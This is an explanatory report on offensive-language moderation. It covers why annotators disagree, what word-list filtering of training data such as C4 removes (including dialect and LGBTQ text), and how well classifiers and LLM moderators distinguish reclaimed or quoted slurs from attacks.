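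The hidden texts used to check annotators' attention need to include both plainly offensive and plainly inoffensive ones. In D3CODE all five were plainly inoffensive, so an annotator who clicked "not offensive at all" 40 times would have passed. If such annotators were more common in some countries, they would have lowered those countries' average offensiveness ratings.

A developer can test whether the question is unclear by giving different wordings to random halves of the annotators and comparing the results. In 2019, Sap and colleagues asked annotators both whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 27% of answers to the first question were "yes", compared with 42.5% for the second. If the question is only "Is this offensive?", each annotator has to guess which of these the developer means, and the vote mixes answers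 to two questions.

Missing context is a particular problem for short posts. "Send them back" could be about refugees or a pair of shoes. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) notes that people who lack context have to infer it, and may do so differently. To test for this, researchers can show half of the annotators the conversation around the post. If the two halves give different answers, the missing context caused at least some of the disagreement. The dialect experiment used this method, with information about the writer instead of a conversation.

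Annotators can miss a slur that isn't used where they live. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a post containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians counted as hate in Australia, Britain and South Africa but not in Singapore or the United States, perhaps because few people there know the word. An "I don't understand" button catches some of these cases, but probably not most. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania used such a button for about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa, even though the comments were in English. People in the first three regions may have been more willing to admit confusion. Asking annotators what a word means would be a better test of whether they understand it.

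Different values are the hardest cause of disagreement to establish, because researchers infer them by ruling out the other explanations. The best direct evidence is a link between people's labels and their separately measured beliefs, like the one between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts. Getting the same answer from a person again later is also evidence, because a value should be more stable than a guess. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that labels with low agreement are not random and still help to train classifiers for offensive language. Discarding every disputed text would therefore remove information about the cases that are hardest to filter.

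### Remedies and what they cost

A clearer definition helps when annotators disagree because the question is unclear, but much less when they disagree because their values differ. Half of the participants in the 21-country study saw a definition of "extremely offensive language", and the differences between regions were somewhat smaller among them but still substantial. The definition relied on words such as "rude" and "vulgar", which people also interpret differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that no set of instructions can completely define a subjective concept and still match what people mean by it.

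Annotators can disagree even when they follow a detailed policy. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's own rules on hateful conduct. They agreed only moderately overall, though more often about extreme hate speech. Detailed definitions also take time to write and teach, and they give more power to whoever writes them.

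Recruiting annotators from the community concerned helps with unfamiliar words and local references. Bazaid and Zubiaga first selected annotators only by where they lived, and some gave very different answers from the rest. The researchers then required annotators to be citizens who were born in the country and lived there. Such requirements slow recruitment, and a few people may speak for millions. Each of the final three groups had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, so no group could represent older people's views.

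Recruiting annotators from a community that a slur targets also requires them to spend hours reading abuse aimed at people like them. Even then, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) predicts low agreement about slurs within targeted communities, partly because members differ over reclaimed use. In the 2021 study by Sap and colleagues, Black and white participants gave similar ratings to posts in African American English, so telling all annotators which dialect they are reading may do more to protect the dialect than recruiting more Black annotators.

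Keeping every label is cheap because the developer has already paid for them. A classifier can then be trained on the share of people who called a text offensive, such as two out of three, instead of a single verdict. Researchers call this share a soft label.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested soft labels on the Arabic comments. With ordinary majority labels, the classifier's estimate of how many annotators would call a comment sexist was wrong by 25 percentage points on average. With soft labels the error fell slightly, to 23 points, and the classifier predicted the majority label about as well as before. It improved on disputed comments but got slightly worse on unanimous ones, and it still couldn't reliably tell which comments people would dispute. The operator still has to decide whether to remove a text that 40% of people find offensive.

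A more ambitious method is to predict each person's or group's view. Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained a classifier to predict each annotator's answer separately, which reduced the average error to 22 points. The classifier works only for the annotators in the dataset, but most website operators want to know what their users think.

Results are mixed on whether demographic information can fill that gap. Wang and colleagues gave language models the age, gender and other traits of annotators. This barely improved predictions of individual ratings, which stayed about 59% accurate. It did help the models predict a text's average rating, especially when they reasoned about how the traits might matter. The correlation between predicted and actual averages rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Such a system can therefore estimate how a population will react, but it would often be wrong about a particular user.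 It also needs personal information that many people would rather not give.

Naming a country in the prompt does not seem to make a model's labels closer to those of people who live there. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, whether posts were hateful "in Singapore", and its answers matched Singaporean labels no better than when they left the country out. Newer models may do better, but they have biases of their own. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, the same definition of sexism they gave their annotators. It matched the annotators' majority label slightly better than their own classifiers did, but a single accuracy score would not show that it too often labeled religious advice about modest dress as sexist, while the classifiers tended to miss subtle sexism.

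Developers can also let a website's operator choose whose view counts. In jury learning, which Bazaid and Zubiaga describe, a model learns to predict each annotator's answer, and the operator then specifies the make-up of an imaginary jury. In the invented example with two countries, the text is labelled offensive when more than 40% of the jury comes from the stricter country. A forum used mainly by people from that country could give them most of the jury seats.

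The main advantage of this method is that it makes the choice of jury visible. An ordinary majority vote also depends on who was chosen to label, usually whoever was available and cheap to hire. But the method needs many labels from each annotator, and an operator can pick a jury to get the result it wants. For example, a company that wanted to remove less content could choose more tolerant jurors and still claim to have consulted the public.

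### The case for a single standard

Some disagreements between annotators shouldn't be settled by compromise. If people with racist beliefs see less racism in anti-Black posts, giving their labels equal weight makes a filter worse at finding racism. Davani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that following a culture's values can also conflict with fairness to marginalized groups within it. In the D3CODE paper, they add that moderation rules should not necessarily differ for a group that is more likely to find content offensive.

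A single standard is also easier to enforce and to check. Tonneau and colleagues could compare Twitter's actions with its stated policy, and they found that only 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared five months later. If the company had promised only to respect each community's sense of offense, it could have explained away almost any tweet that stayed up. A single standard also helps users, who can't be expected to know how people in another country will judge a post.

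These are good arguments for having one written rule, but they don't show that one pool of annotators can apply it well everywhere. An annotator who doesn't know a slur will miss it, however clear the rule is. An existing standard may also fit its users badly. In the 21-country study, scores from Perspective matched the views of Latin American and Arab participants better than those of North Americans, although the researchers assume that most websites using its English version were North American.

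A rule can be universal in some respects and local in others. For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) worked with local teams in six Asian countries to develop a test of AI models. Three local raters judged a sample of the models' answers, rating separately whether each was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate. For example, advice to give someone a clock is safe anywhere but inappropriate in Chinese culture, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral.

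A company could similarly ban attacks on people for their race or religion everywhere, but judge swearing and blasphemy by local standards. Annotators would answer two questions about each post, "Does this attack a group?" and "Is this too rude for this site?", and the company would count the votes on each separately. Disagreement about the first question would be a reason to look for missing context or an unfamiliar slur. Disagreement about the second might just mean that manners differ between places.

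## What is lost when word lists are used to clean training data?

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, many of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers use software to filter out some of these pages. The best-known example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers built from a 2019 snapshot of the archive. They dropped every page that contained a word from a list a stock photo company had written for its search box.

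### A list written for a search box

Shutterstock compiled *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to keep bad words out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. It chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company calls its answers subjective and says they vary with culture, language and geography. It published 28 lists, including one for Canadian French and one for Klingon, and invited anyone to add to them.

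A search box can sensibly leave some words out of its suggestions. If it doesn't suggest "nude", a customer can still type the word, so a mistake does almost no harm. Deleting a whole page from a model's training data because it contains "nude" is much more drastic.

The rule behind C4 treats every word on its list the same. The English list includes "sex", "porn", the anti-gay f-slur and the variant of the n-word ending in -a, and a single match with any of them removes the page. The rule removes a clinic's page that mentions sex once, just as it removes a page with a racial slur in every line. It also removes a page that uses "ass" to mean a donkey. Yet in the international ratings, "sex" was one of the English words that offended hardly anyone.

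The rule also applies regardless of how a word is used. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) lists real sentences that contain commonly blocked words. In one, the writer feels like shouting "fuck" after a couple of weeks with the in-laws. In another, the writer suggests that some people should be raped and dumped by the road. A list that includes both words treats the sentences alike.

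Long pages are more likely to be removed. If one word in 5,000 were on the list, scattered at random, a page of 400 words would have an 8% chance of removal and a page of 4,000 words a 55% chance. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list, and its counts fit this pattern. The list removed about 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens, which are words or parts of words (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that stayed.

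Google built T5's English vocabulary from the pages cleaned with the list, so the vocabulary has no entry for "sex", and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed pages at random and had software sort them into 50 clusters by the words they used. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. (Some contained hate speech, so the other 69% of pages were not all harmless.)

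The researchers also searched for 22 groups of identity words, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "women", and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientations had the strongest association, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages contained nothing offensive or sexual. Some of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage.

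Most of the pages in that small sample were therefore offensive or sexual, as a defender of the list would expect. The word "lesbian" is common in pornography, so any filter that works against pornography will remove many pages that mention lesbians. The loss that matters is the harmless fifth or third of the pages, which a more careful filter could have kept.

A more recent audit found a similar pattern for other groups. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four training-data filters, including the Shutterstock list, on newer Common Crawl text. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

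These percentages look alarming partly because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show that when any of the four flags a sentence about transgender people, the list is usually one of the filters that flagged it, not that the list removes three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. The list also flagged 99.3% of the mentions of Central America in this set, a figure so high that a batch of similar pornographic pages may well explain it.

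Two linguistics students read 500 of the audited sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences that the systems disagreed on, so the share could be lower for flagged text in general.

### Whose English the list removed

In their most quoted result, Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in what they call Hispanic-aligned English. It removed only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English and 7.2% in a fourth, "other" category. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English.

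These figures depend on a program that estimates the dialect of a text. Its developers trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity, so that it learned which words are typical of places where, for example, many Black people live. It gives each page a probability for each of the four categories, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the page to the most probable one. The program has no information about who wrote a page, and the tweets it was trained on differ considerably from web pages.

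The program used to identify African American English in C4 makes many mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, to read texts that the program had labeled as the dialect. Where the program was 50% to 60% sure, the readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts. Where it was more than 90% sure, they found them in only 23%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

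The 42% is therefore not the share of Black writers' pages that the list removed. Some of the pages counted may have been song lyrics, which often contain listed words no matter who posts them. In principle, misclassified pages could account for most of the gap between the dialects.

Evidence from grammar suggests that they don't account for all of it. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 constructions common in the dialect, such as the missing verb in "he running". Every construction was rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the list. The missing verb was the most common construction in the unfiltered version but much less prominent in the filtered one, so the list changed the mix of features as well as the amount of text.

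Deas and colleagues also credit the list with removing some text that the readers found stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. Plenty of such text remained, including spellings such as "fuk" that the list doesn't contain. But the readers agreed little about what was stereotyped or unsuitable, so this part of the study is weak evidence for or against the list.

The list accounts for only part of the shortage. African American English makes up 0.11% of C4 even without the list, by the same program's count. Across 12 collections of training text and their variants, the share ranged from 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational pages to 0.18% in one with relatively little filtering.

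### Other filters lose different things

C4's rule is one of many used to filter training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data, then tested seven filters on Common Crawl pages from August 2024. They looked at sentences that name a real person and used Wikidata, a public database, to find the person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

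The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list (slurs) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
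| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| "Quality": resembles Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| "Quality": resembles pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list removed sentences about Western women at almost twice the rate of sentences about Western men. Among the Western women removed by this list and the other harm filters, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from removing pornography, as intended. But the list's most frequent match was "dick", and since every sentence names somebody, some of these matches were probably men called Dick. If so, the figure for men is too high and the true gap is wider.

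The slur list's five most frequent matches were "slave", "blacks", a slur for lesbians, "of white" and "married to". The list would therefore flag a history of slavery and, apparently, a wedding announcement.

The three classifiers removed less than 1% of the sentences about any group, and Perspective removed sentences about each group at nearly the same rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier had no human labels to show how much harmful text each classifier missed, so these lower removal rates don't show that the classifiers are safer than the Shutterstock list. The classifiers also often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Stranisci and colleagues later found that the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, while all four of their filters passed an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad.

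By far the largest losses came from the "quality" filters, which are classifiers trained to tell a respected source, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages and then discard text that looks too unlike the source. These filters removed 11% to 45% of sentences, and they removed more of the sentences about men than of those about women.

Word lists can leave most harmful sentences in the data. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and around 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit version kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Harmful sentences were more likely than others to be kept, so this kind of cleaning increased their share of the corpus.

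Quality filters can also remove dialect and slang. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that use trained models to assess language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Surprisingly, two of the exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that how well a model had learned a slang term correlated with the quality scores of sentences containing it, but not with their toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that dropping the word list while keeping the quality filter may not help these groups much.

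### What developers disclose

Outsiders could measure the damage to C4 because its makers published their rules and Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the list. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that such openness had become rare by early 2025. They list the reports on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 among those that describe no filtering of harmful text from training data. Google's report on its Gemma models briefly mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but doesn't specify which words or groups the filters affect.

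Some smaller projects disclose much more, and their filters show that the problems of C4 persist. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose developer dropped every document that contained a word on a list printed in the report. The filter drops a document for containing *verdomme* ("damn"), just as it does for a slur against Muslim women who wear headscarves. The list also includes *pleuritis*, a swear word that is also the medical name for an inflammation around the lungs, and *zak*, which can be an insult but usually means a bag or pocket. The developer admits that some of the words have harmless meanings and plans to use other methods in future.

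*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an even broader rule, which blocks an entire website if more than a very small share of its pages contain banned expressions. The developers accepted losing many harmless sites because they cared more about preventing harmful behavior in the finished models.

*Apertus* (2025), a multilingual model, relies on classifiers instead of word lists. In each of nine languages, its developers removed the 5% of documents that a classifier scored most toxic. This avoids absurd single-word matches, but it removes the same share of Polish as of English, even if one contains far more abuse. The classifiers also learned from labels that treated any toxicity above zero as toxic, so a mild insult and a call for violence counted the same in training, much as "ass" and a slur do on the Shutterstock list.

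### Does filtering make models behave better?

The argument for filtering is that a model that has read less abuse should produce less of it. This argument is strongest for models that anyone can download. A company that runs its own chatbot can check each reply before the user sees it, but, as Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toxicity of the Commons*, the developer of a downloadable model cannot. Other people can also retrain the model to undo its safety training.

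In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of filtering by training 28 language models on differently selected text. Removing pages that Perspective scored as toxic made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognizing it and at answering questions across a range of subjects, even though every model had extra training on these tasks before being tested. Quality filtering made the models better at most tasks but substantially more likely to produce toxic text, which fits the finding that harmful sentences tend to survive this filtering.

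Platforms increasingly use language models to filter toxic content. If developers remove too much abuse from the training data, a model may become more polite but worse at recognizing abuse.

These results may not apply well today. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the pages to remove and to score what the models wrote, so part of the improvement may come from the models avoiding whatever Perspective scores as toxic. If Perspective scores a dialect as more toxic than it is, a model that never uses that dialect will get a better score without being any less hostile. The models were also very small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and had not gone through the later training that teaches chatbots how to behave.

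The experiments still show that text rated toxic can be useful for training. In one of the two collections that Longpre and colleagues examined, books were rated the most toxic type of source but were also among the most useful.

### Tagging, rewriting and looking elsewhere

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to build collections of web text. A classifier is the obvious alternative, but it makes its own mistakes, including those it learned from annotators who misjudged a dialect. Other approaches keep more of the text.

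One alternative to deleting suspicious pages is to tag them and leave them in. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a collection that labels pages as "adult" if they come from websites on a blocklist. In its French portion, 1,063 of the 32,870 "adult" pages came from tetu.com, the site of a French LGBTQ magazine. A developer who notices this bad label can ignore it for that site. Few people would have known about the mistake if the pages had been deleted.

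Tags can also help during training. Arnett and colleagues report that Google marked part of the training text for its PaLM 2 model with toxicity scores from Perspective. A model trained this way can learn both what abuse looks like and that it is abuse. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta identified toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

Arnett and colleagues work with old books and newspapers that are out of copyright, and propose rewriting the worst text. Ordinary filters do badly on this material. In one collection of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal. A classifier designed for modern web pages gave high toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and scored words such as "army" too high.

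A custom classifier scores each passage from 0 to 3 for racism, sexism, religious bias, bias against disabled people, and violence. Passages with low totals stay as they are. A language model writes a content warning for passages with a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in a single category, and rewrites those with a total of 7 or more to remove the toxicity while keeping the style.

This makes far finer distinctions than a word list, but it adds up scores across categories. A passage that openly promotes racial hatred but scores in no other category totals 3 and gets only a warning, while one with moderate bias in several categories can reach 7 and be rewritten. (A later section covers better ways to grade severity.) Rewriting also falsifies the historical record. A model trained only on cleaned-up newspapers from the 1880s would misrepresent how people then wrote about race. Arnett and colleagues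 did not train a model on the resulting data, so it is unclear how much the warnings or the rewriting would improve a model's behavior.

None of these methods can supply text that is missing from the web. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday African American speech than rap lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online. A developer who wants a model to understand the dialect would therefore have to collect more transcripts, preferably with the consent and help of its speakers.

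## Can filters tell a reclaimed or quoted slur from an attack?

Word lists nearly always include the words that people judge worst, and a list's mistakes are easiest to see with these words. A list treats the n-word the same in a stranger's insult, a greeting between two Black friends, a journalist's quotation from a trial and a victim's report of abuse. Masking a stray "fuck" does the writer little harm. But the people who greet each other with a slur, or have to report one, are mostly the people it targets, so a filter that removes every use also silences the people it is meant to protect.

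### What members of the targeted groups would report

To measure how often a filter gets such posts wrong, researchers need to know the right answers, and the obvious people to ask are members of the targeted groups. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Christina Chance and colleagues collected about 12,000 posts containing the n-word, the anti-gay f-slur or "bitch", and selected 100 for each word. Annotators from communities that have reclaimed these words saw only the text of each post and answered seven questions about it, such as whether the use was derogatory and whom it was aimed at.

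The annotators often disagreed. Across all questions, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance) was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay f-slur and 0.21 for "bitch". Agreement was highest on whether a use was derogatory (0.19 to 0.33) and lower on whether and how a word was reclaimed (0.05 to 0.18).

Two of the questions were whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers, calculated from the study's counts.

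| Word | Author in the group | Author outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 24 | 54 |
| The anti-gay f-slur | 29 | 56 |
| Bitch | 41 | 56 |

The author's supposed identity made a large difference to the annotators' answers, but no simple rule based on identity fits them. Exempting members of the group would leave up many posts that annotators wanted reported, and banning everyone else from using the slur would remove many posts that they would have left alone. When the author of a post containing the n-word wasn't Black, annotators wanted about half of the posts reported but did not agree on which ones (alpha = −0.06).

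The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict these answers. It relied most often on whether the author was supposed to be in the group, whether the annotator found the use derogatory, and whether the author was using the slur about themselves. It relied on group membership so often partly because the researchers entered each post twice and changed only the supposed author.

Annotators were 56 percentage points more likely to change their answer depending on the author's group when a post quoted the n-word than when a post discussed Black identity. Quoting the other two words had no such effect. This fits Bolinger's point that a speaker who quotes the n-word in full could have used the short form instead. The finding also means that a rule allowing all quotations would not satisfy everyone the n-word targets.

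Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post said that "bitches" wanted a "lemonade moment". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Personal history also mattered. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay f-slur, seeing it as mainly belonging to gay men who are not trans.

The researchers recruited all 21 annotators through professional networks for people who work on AI, so the percentages could be quite different among the wider public. Only six of the 21 labeled posts containing the n-word. The paper is inconsistent about the other 15. In one place it gives six for the f-slur and nine for "bitch", and in another it reverses those numbers. The counts of answers fit the first version. The posts are also not typical of Twitter, because the researchers chose ones that a classifier had scored as highly toxic or not toxic.

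### How automated systems label the same posts

Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, the classifier that closes at the end of 2026. It gave every post containing the n-word at least 0.40 for "identity attack". On average, its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report a post by 0.14 when they assumed the author was not Black, and by 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. In effect, Perspective scored every post containing the word as if its author were not Black. It also gave a high score to a post that used the British slang word for cigarettes and was about smoking 20 at once.

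In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight possible replacements on the same 300 posts. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The other four were related general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The researchers labeled each post reclaimed or derogatory by majority vote of its annotators, then converted each system's output into one of those two labels.

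They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose the annotators and a system each label 59% of posts as reclaimed. They would agree on about 52% of posts by chance. If they actually agree on 66%, that is 14 points above chance out of a possible 48, so kappa is about 0.3.

That is roughly the best result in the audit. Across the three words, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The systems did best on "bitch" and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was negative and the highest was 0.04. In 59% of the posts, the word was reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the researchers gave them definitions of the two uses.

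WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers designed it mainly to catch harmful requests to chatbots, so this result is a reason not to use it on social media posts, but it does not show that WildGuard fails at its intended task. Llama Guard 3's errors are harder to excuse because its written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for characteristics such as race, which a friendly greeting does not do. It still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-slur at high rates, and usually put them in the same hate category as attacks.

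But the audit is probably too harsh on these systems. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group when they judged whether a word was reclaimed, but the basic prompt did not give the language models this instruction. A model that treated the author as an outsider could therefore be marked wrong for an answer that was sensible under that assumption. The annotators also agreed so little with one another that their majority is an unreliable standard. It would be fairer to compare how often a system and a single annotator each match the majority of the remaining annotators.

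### Why one extra sentence raised ShieldGemma's score

ShieldGemma reads a policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. Chance and Chang first used Google's standard hate speech policy, then added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. This gain is not evidence that one added sentence can teach such a model to tell a reclaimed slur from an attack.

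F1 combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of posts labeled reclaimed that were in fact reclaimed, and recall is the share of reclaimed posts that the system labeled reclaimed. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are fairly high. It does not count the derogatory posts that the system labeled correctly.

When most posts are reclaimed, a system can therefore raise its F1 just by becoming more lenient. The table shows three invented filters applied to 100 posts, 59 reclaimed and 41 derogatory, the same split as in the audit.

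| Filter | Reclaimed posts allowed | Derogatory posts allowed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 14 | 0.43 |
| Lenient | 40 | 27 | 0.63 |
| Allows everything | 59 | 41 | 0.74 |

The strict filter allows about a third of each kind of post and the lenient one about two-thirds, so neither can tell the two kinds apart. Kappa is close to zero for both, and also for a filter that allows everything. Yet F1 rises from the strict filter to the lenient one by almost the same amount as it does for ShieldGemma, and it is higher still when every post is allowed.

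ShieldGemma's actual change was similar. The extra statement lowered the probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system therefore distinguished the two uses to some extent, but for the n-word the reductions were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for "bitch" the probability fell more for derogatory posts. Because the system flags posts that score above 0.5, only those that had scored slightly above that changed label. Under the amended policy, it stopped flagging some greetings but also let more attacks through.

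Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved when the prompt defined the two uses, while Llama 3 and a model trained on chatbot conversations got worse. The prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, which may account for some of the improvement.

The definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their decisions. Without them, the models pointed to details such as emojis or slang, but when given the definitions, they repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, became prominent in their explanations of why posts were derogatory. A moderator may think such an explanation reflects a careful reading of the post when it mostly restates the definitions.

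### Quotation is easier to recognize than reclamation

Quoted slurs should be easier for filters to recognize than reclaimed ones, because a quotation usually comes with some evidence that the words are someone else's. The writer may name the original speaker, use quotation marks or object to what was said. A greeting that uses a reclaimed slur may contain no sign that it is friendly. With the right instructions, filters do recognize quoted slurs more easily.

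*HateCheck* (2020) introduced a way to test whether filters can tell reclaimed or quoted slurs from attacks. It uses short sentences, each written to check one ability, and pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that contain similar words. According to *Checking HateCheck* (2022), the test has 144 sentences that express hate with a slur, 81 that use a reclaimed slur and 30 that use a word that can be a slur but here has an innocent meaning. Another 173 quote hate to denounce it, for example by calling the statement that some group "are scum" deeply hurtful.

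Denunciations like these are a form of counter-speech, replies that challenge hateful speech. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested systems on pairs of hateful statements and replies that experts had written. Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 21% of the replies as hateful, and GPT-4 flagged 8.9%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether a reply was using hateful language or only mentioning it, the model mistook mention for use 20% of the time.

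GPT-4's errors also depended on whom a reply defended. It flagged 12% of replies about hatred of Jewish people but only 1% of those about hatred of women. A filter with this pattern makes it harder to answer antisemitism than sexism.

GPT-4 seemed to make more mistakes when replies contained quotation marks. It wrongly flagged 29% of those replies, compared with 7% of the others. This is a weak result for hate speech, because the percentages imply that only seven of the 90 replies contained quotation marks and that GPT-4 got two of those wrong. The difference was similar, and statistically significant, for replies to misinformation. By contrast, the Italian experiments by Cepollaro and colleagues found that readers considered a reported slur less offensive inside quotation marks.

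Better prompting fixed most of the errors. The researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, showed it examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Unlike ShieldGemma, GPT-4 got better at separating the two kinds of text.

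The difference is probably more in the posts than in the models. Posts that quote a slur contain signs of quotation that a prompt can tell a model to look for, but a prompt can't tell it how to find out whether a five-word greeting was written by a Black person. Still, experts who write example replies are likely to state their disapproval more clearly than an angry victim would. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people could exploit a lenient rule by disguising attacks as counter-speech.

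Invented test sentences are generally easier to classify than real posts. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Agreement among its annotators was 0.85, far higher than any in the study of reclaimed slurs, because the sentences were meant to be unambiguous. The language models tested still did poorly on counter-speech, and worse on slang.

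Their test leaves out reclaimed slurs because they found no such use in these languages or in several others spoken in the region. If they are right, an exemption written for American English would protect little speech in these languages. The test cannot show whether filters block any reclaimed uses they missed.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

The eight systems that Chance and Chang audited date from about 2024, and GPT-4 is older. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, but there are few tests of recent models on these posts.

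Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a leading model from late 2025, on tweets without giving it examples of correct answers. It found a large share of the hateful tweets but also wrongly flagged a great many others, partly because only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. They did not report its results on slurs separately. The older classifiers in the study sometimes flagged quoted or mentioned hate by mistake, but more of their false positives came from offensive language that targeted no protected group.

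*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test, a competition in which 19 teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ terms in 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English. Five native speakers labeled each post, and their agreement was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English.

The winning English system gave Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025, information about reclaimed terms and scored a macro F1 of 0.64. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all the others, so a system can't score well just by being lenient. Only 9% of the English posts were reclaimed, so always answering "not reclaimed" would have scored about 0.48. The Claude system did clearly better than that but was far from reliable.

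The best Italian systems reached 0.90, mostly with smaller models trained on labeled posts, but a system could get many answers right by memorizing which words and spellings go with which label, much as a word list would. One common Italian slur for gay men often appeared with two letters swapped, and in the test posts the altered spelling occurred only in reclaimed uses. The word "trans" appeared in 451 posts labeled not reclaimed and only five labeled reclaimed. A system that relied on these patterns would fail as soon as hostile users adopted the altered spelling.

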